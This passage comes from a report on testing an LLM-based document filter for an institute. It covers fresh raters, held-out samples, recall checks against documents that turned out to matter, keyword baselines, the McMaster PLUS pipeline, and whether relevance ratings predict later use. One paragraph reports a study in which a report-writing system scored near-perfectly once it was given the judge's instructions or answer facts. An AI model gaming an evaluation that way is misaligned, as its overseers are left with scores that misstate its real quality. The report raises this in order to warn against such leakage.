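Human judgements can also become a less reliable test if developers keep reusing them. Researchers have tested their rankers on TREC's 2019 collection for years, choosing designs that score well on it and training new models to imitate earlier top scorers. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the top-scoring rankers would still rank highest if different people judged the documents. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged the documents for 43 queries without seeing the original grades. They looked up unfamiliar subjects in a closed search engine to avoid seeing the old judgements.

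About 94 per cent of pairs of systems were in the same order under the new grades as under the old ones. The exceptions were mainly LLM rankers and models trained to copy them, which often moved down the ranking. Rankers based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered BM25's results.

Parry and colleagues suspect that some ranking models have fitted one group's interpretation of the queries. One query asked about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) in cerebral palsy. One assessor imagined a worried sibling asking it and another imagined someone with medical knowledge, so they wanted different documents. A ranking model tuned to either interpretation would look worse to the other assessor.

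Fitting is only one possible explanation. GPT-4o's rankings were steadier when a better search supplied the documents, which Parry and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to the order it receives them in. RankZephyr, another model trained on an LLM's rankings, often gained places. The result is a reason to get fresh judgements, but it doesn't prove that every model that fell had been overfitted.

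Parry and colleagues also turned the new assessors' judgements into rankings. The best of these scored about 0.81 against the original grades, and they warn that a ranker scoring higher may be copying the original assessors' opinions. If the institute keeps tuning its filter on the same 300 labelled items, a very high score on them may likewise mean that the filter is copying the opinions of the people who labelled them.

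### Fresh raters and held-out items

A held-out sample is a set of items that nobody uses to train the filter, edit the rubric or choose between versions. The institute should hold out whole weeks instead of scattered items, because several outlets often cover the same story and a near-copy of a held-out item could end up in the training data. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, recommends breaking results down by group where appropriate. At the institute, this would show whether results are worse for annexes than for news.

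The raters should be people whose ratings did not train the filter, such as former staff or analysts at a partner organisation, and they should not see the judge's grades before giving their own. New raters from the same office would correct for one person's habits but would probably share the office's opinions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that experts decide what information matters and an LLM only checks whether a text contains it. The drone team could apply this by writing down what it needs to know this month before anyone looks at what the filter found.

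If staff have to check the judge's labels, the institute can test whether they really do by inserting deliberately wrong ones, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer approves five of the ten wrong labels in a batch of a hundred, their approval of the other ninety is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

To compare two versions of the filter, raters need to read only the items that one version selected and the other did not. Suppose a new version replaces three of the ten items in the email. If one of the three old items was useful and two of the three new ones are, the email improves from eight useful items to nine. With 33 differing items from each version, or eleven days of emails, the institute would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The 66 ratings would take one person a little over three hours. Comparing two separate sets of complete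 emails would take nearly 400 ratings for the same chance.

The held-out sample becomes a target if developers keep trying versions until one scores well on it. Suppose twenty equally good versions each send a different 100 items, of which 80 per cent are useful on average. The best of the twenty will score about 87 per cent by luck. The institute should use each sample for one decision, then move it to the training data and collect a new one.

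### Documents the filter should have caught

The institute can also list documents that turned out to matter and check how many its filter would have shortlisted. This measures recall on the items the institute most wants, which are so rare that an audit sample of rejected items would contain few of them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 survey of how AI search engines cite their sources, advises keeping at least one measure that needs no LLM judge, and this recall check is a good candidate.

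The list could include rulings that overturned a recommendation, evidence that a client or critic raised, and sources that a government cited in its final decision. Medicine already has an equivalent in UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* found that in most specialties, UpToDate eventually cites only 1 to 2 per cent of published research. An organisation could test a medical filter by checking whether it would have selected those studies when they came out.

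Documents that staff first found through the filter don't belong on the list, because the filter caught them by definition. The test should also give the filter only information that was available when each document arrived. An LLM trained on later text may score a ruling highly because the ruling has since become famous, so the documents should be newer than the model's training data.

If the filter catches 40 of 50 such documents, its recall on documents like these is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. If it catches all 50, the institute can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent. Finding 50 might take a year, but ten misses are enough to show whether most misses are annexes.

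Invented documents can fill gaps in the list. At the design company Canva, an LLM creates an item, several near misses and a query like one from a user trying to find the item again. Canva then knows the right answer without reading anyone's private files, and it later tests promising changes on real users. The institute could disguise twenty real annexes by changing the names and figures in them, then run them through a copy of the filter. Having a person make the changes avoids a test in which one LLM writes the documents and a similar one scores them.

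This test is easy to defeat by accident. If someone adds a line to the rubric about each missed document, the filter may eventually catch the whole list without catching any more of next year's documents. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a report-writing system could achieve near-perfect scores when given parts of the test it would face, such as the judge's instructions or the list of facts the judge would look for. The institute should show developers half of its list and keep the rest secret. It should also record the length of the shortlist, because a filter could catch every document on the list by shortlisting everything.

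### Comparison with a simple baseline

A filter can pass these tests and still be no better than a much simpler method. For the institute, a fair baseline might be a keyword search of twenty trusted sources, with the newest items first. People should grade the comparison, because an automatic grade could be wrong in either direction. Several of Meng and colleagues' judges overrated BM25, a keyword-ranking method, and LLM judges can also overrate LLM rankers.

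Suppose the filter's email has nine useful items and the email from the baseline keyword search has seven, with four useful items in both. Raters then need to read only the 12 items a day that appear in just one email, six from each. Five days would give 60 items, enough for about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the filter is barely better, the institute could use the keyword search for the email and the filter only to look for what the search misses.

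People who want the new filter to outperform a keyword search can easily get that result by choosing poor keywords. The institute's librarian, or whoever is most sceptical of the filter, should choose the keywords and have as much time to improve the search as the developers had to tune the filter.

### How McMaster separates rigour from relevance

McMaster University in Canada runs a literature service for clinicians, McMaster PLUS, that asks different people different questions about each article. Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues (2024), in *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit*, describe the process:

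1. Each night, software searches about 125 clinical journals for studies of suitable types.
2. A classifier removes articles that are unlikely to meet the service's standards.
3. Trained staff check the remaining articles against explicit criteria for scientific rigour, and a clinician with research expertise reviews their assessments.
4. Clinicians in the relevant fields, from a pool of about 6,000, rate how relevant each article is to their practice and how newsworthy it is, each on a seven-point scale.
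5. Articles that score at least 4 on relevance and newsworthiness go out in email alerts.

A badly designed trial never reaches the clinicians, so it can't be selected for its popularity. A sound study that nobody needs is rejected at the fourth step. The staff also agree closely about rigour, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 in every category.

The institute shouldn't copy the order of the steps exactly, because a strict check on rigour would remove a flawed study that a minister has quoted, and the institute has to answer that study. Labelling it "weak evidence, widely quoted" would keep the study visible and the two judgements separate.

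McMaster also tested an earlier classifier in a way the institute could copy. *Boosting efficiency in a clinical literature surveillance system with LightGBM* (Lokker, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2024) describes how the classifier was run on 5,253 new articles. Staff, who did not see its predictions, read all 2,856 articles it passed, and about 777 met the standard. They also read a random 584 of the 2,397 it rejected and found four that it should have passed.

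The classifier's recall was 99.5 per cent among the articles that staff read. But staff found four misses in the 584 rejected articles they read, which suggests about 16 misses among all the rejected articles. That lowers the estimated recall to 97.9 per cent, with a plausible range from 95.9 to 99.9. The classifier reduced the number of articles to appraise by about 45 per cent. A newer model that McMaster now uses keeps recall at 99 per cent and reduces the appraisal work by 60 per cent.

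The test also had a simple baseline, the search used alone in 2019. Staff then read 4.6 articles for each one that met the standard, compared with 3.7 in 2021 with the classifier. The real gain was probably larger, because the 2021 articles included many weak studies of COVID-19. Without the classifier, staff would have had to read about 6.6 of the 2021 articles for each one that met the standard.

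The classifier saw only titles and abstracts, and all four articles it missed met the criteria only because of information in their full text. The institute's filter may miss annexes for the same reason. If fresh raters also judge from summaries, they will miss the same documents and the filter will appear to have done well, so at least some raters need to read the full text.

### Do ratings predict use or benefit?

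McMaster's tests show that its classifier finds articles that meet its standards, but not that those articles help patients. The Information Assessment Method, a questionnaire used by more than 15,000 Canadian doctors and pharmacists, is meant to come closer to measuring patient benefit. Respondents report separately whether an emailed item taught them something, whether it was relevant to a patient, whether they would use it, and whether they expected the patient to benefit.

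*When Educational Material Is Delivered* (Badran, Pluye and Grad, 2017) summarises a study by Pluye and colleagues (2012) in which family doctors returned 1,109 questionnaires about summaries of medical evidence. The doctors rated the information relevant in 75 per cent of the questionnaires but reported a use for it in only 54 per cent. Even if all the information with a reported use was also rated relevant, more than a quarter of the relevant ratings had no reported use.

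Other measures of value don't follow relevance ratings closely either. Galvao and colleagues (2013) combined 4,574 relevance ratings by doctors, covering 194 research summaries, into an index. It correlated only weakly with the studies' citation counts or strength of evidence, so an organisation would select different items depending on which measure it used. This doesn't show that the doctors were wrong, because citations are a poor measure of benefit to patients.

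Satisfaction is even weaker evidence that the selection serves the goal. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Educational Email Alerts for Family Physicians* reviews nine studies. In the three that covered satisfaction and usefulness, doctors were highly satisfied with the alerts and found them useful. In the one that measured knowledge, subscribers became more familiar with recent research, but their medical knowledge did not improve.

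An email can still change what people do. Badran and colleagues describe a randomised trial by McMullin and Singh (2006) of 14 American doctors, some of whom received a single email about patients with heart disease and high cholesterol that let them change a prescription with one click. Doctors who received it changed prescriptions more often, and their patients with the highest cholesterol later had lower levels than similar patients in the other group. The trial measured prescriptions and blood tests rather than opinions, but it was small, and the email did much more than recommend an article. None of these studies tests whether items with higher ratings do more good.

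### Asking later whether an item was used

The institute can look for that link itself by asking staff about items at least three months after they went out. Staff would answer "Did you use this?" and "Did it change what we advised?" without seeing their earlier ratings.

The test could start with 100 items that most staff accepted and 100 that most rejected. If staff used 20 per cent of the accepted items and 6 per cent of the rejected ones, this sample would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they used both kinds equally often, ratings would be a poor guide to usefulness, however accurately the filter predicted them. Thirty people sharing the 200 items would have about seven each.

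Items change decisions too rarely for the institute to compare two versions of the filter by counting those changes. If 2 per cent of one version's items change a decision and 3 per cent of the other's do, the institute would need about 3,800 items from each to detect the difference, or a year and a half of emails per version. It would learn more from reading about each changed decision than from counting them.

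Many people don't answer questions asked later. In a Brazilian project described in *Disseminating health evidence summaries to increase evidence use in health care*, 339 people volunteered, 186 assessed at least one summary and 90 completed the final survey. *Effect of a Social Norm Email Feedback Program on the Unnecessary Prescription* reports that 89 per cent of the doctors who answered a survey said the emails had changed their behaviour. But only 102 of 906 answered, so the share among all 906 could be anywhere from 10 to 99 per cent, even if everyone who answered was right about their own behaviour. The institute would do better to ask staff about 200 items in person than to email them about 2,000.

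Checking the institute's published advice for citations avoids relying on memory, but it misses warnings that lead a team to drop a proposal. The choice of record also affects which items look useful. *Association Between Citations, Altmetrics, and Article Views in Pediatric Research* ranked 1,162 articles by citations and by page views, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the two rankings. Readers viewed clinical guidelines more than any other type of article, while original research received more citations than articles that were neither research nor guidelines.

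As soon as managers start counting how often staff use the selected items, use becomes a target, and staff can add references they didn't need. A filter trained on those citations will learn to pick whatever is easy to cite. Records of use are too valuable to keep out of training altogether, so the institute could randomly set aside half of them for testing. It should also ask staff whether and how their advice would have differed without the item, because an unnecessary reference would have made no difference.
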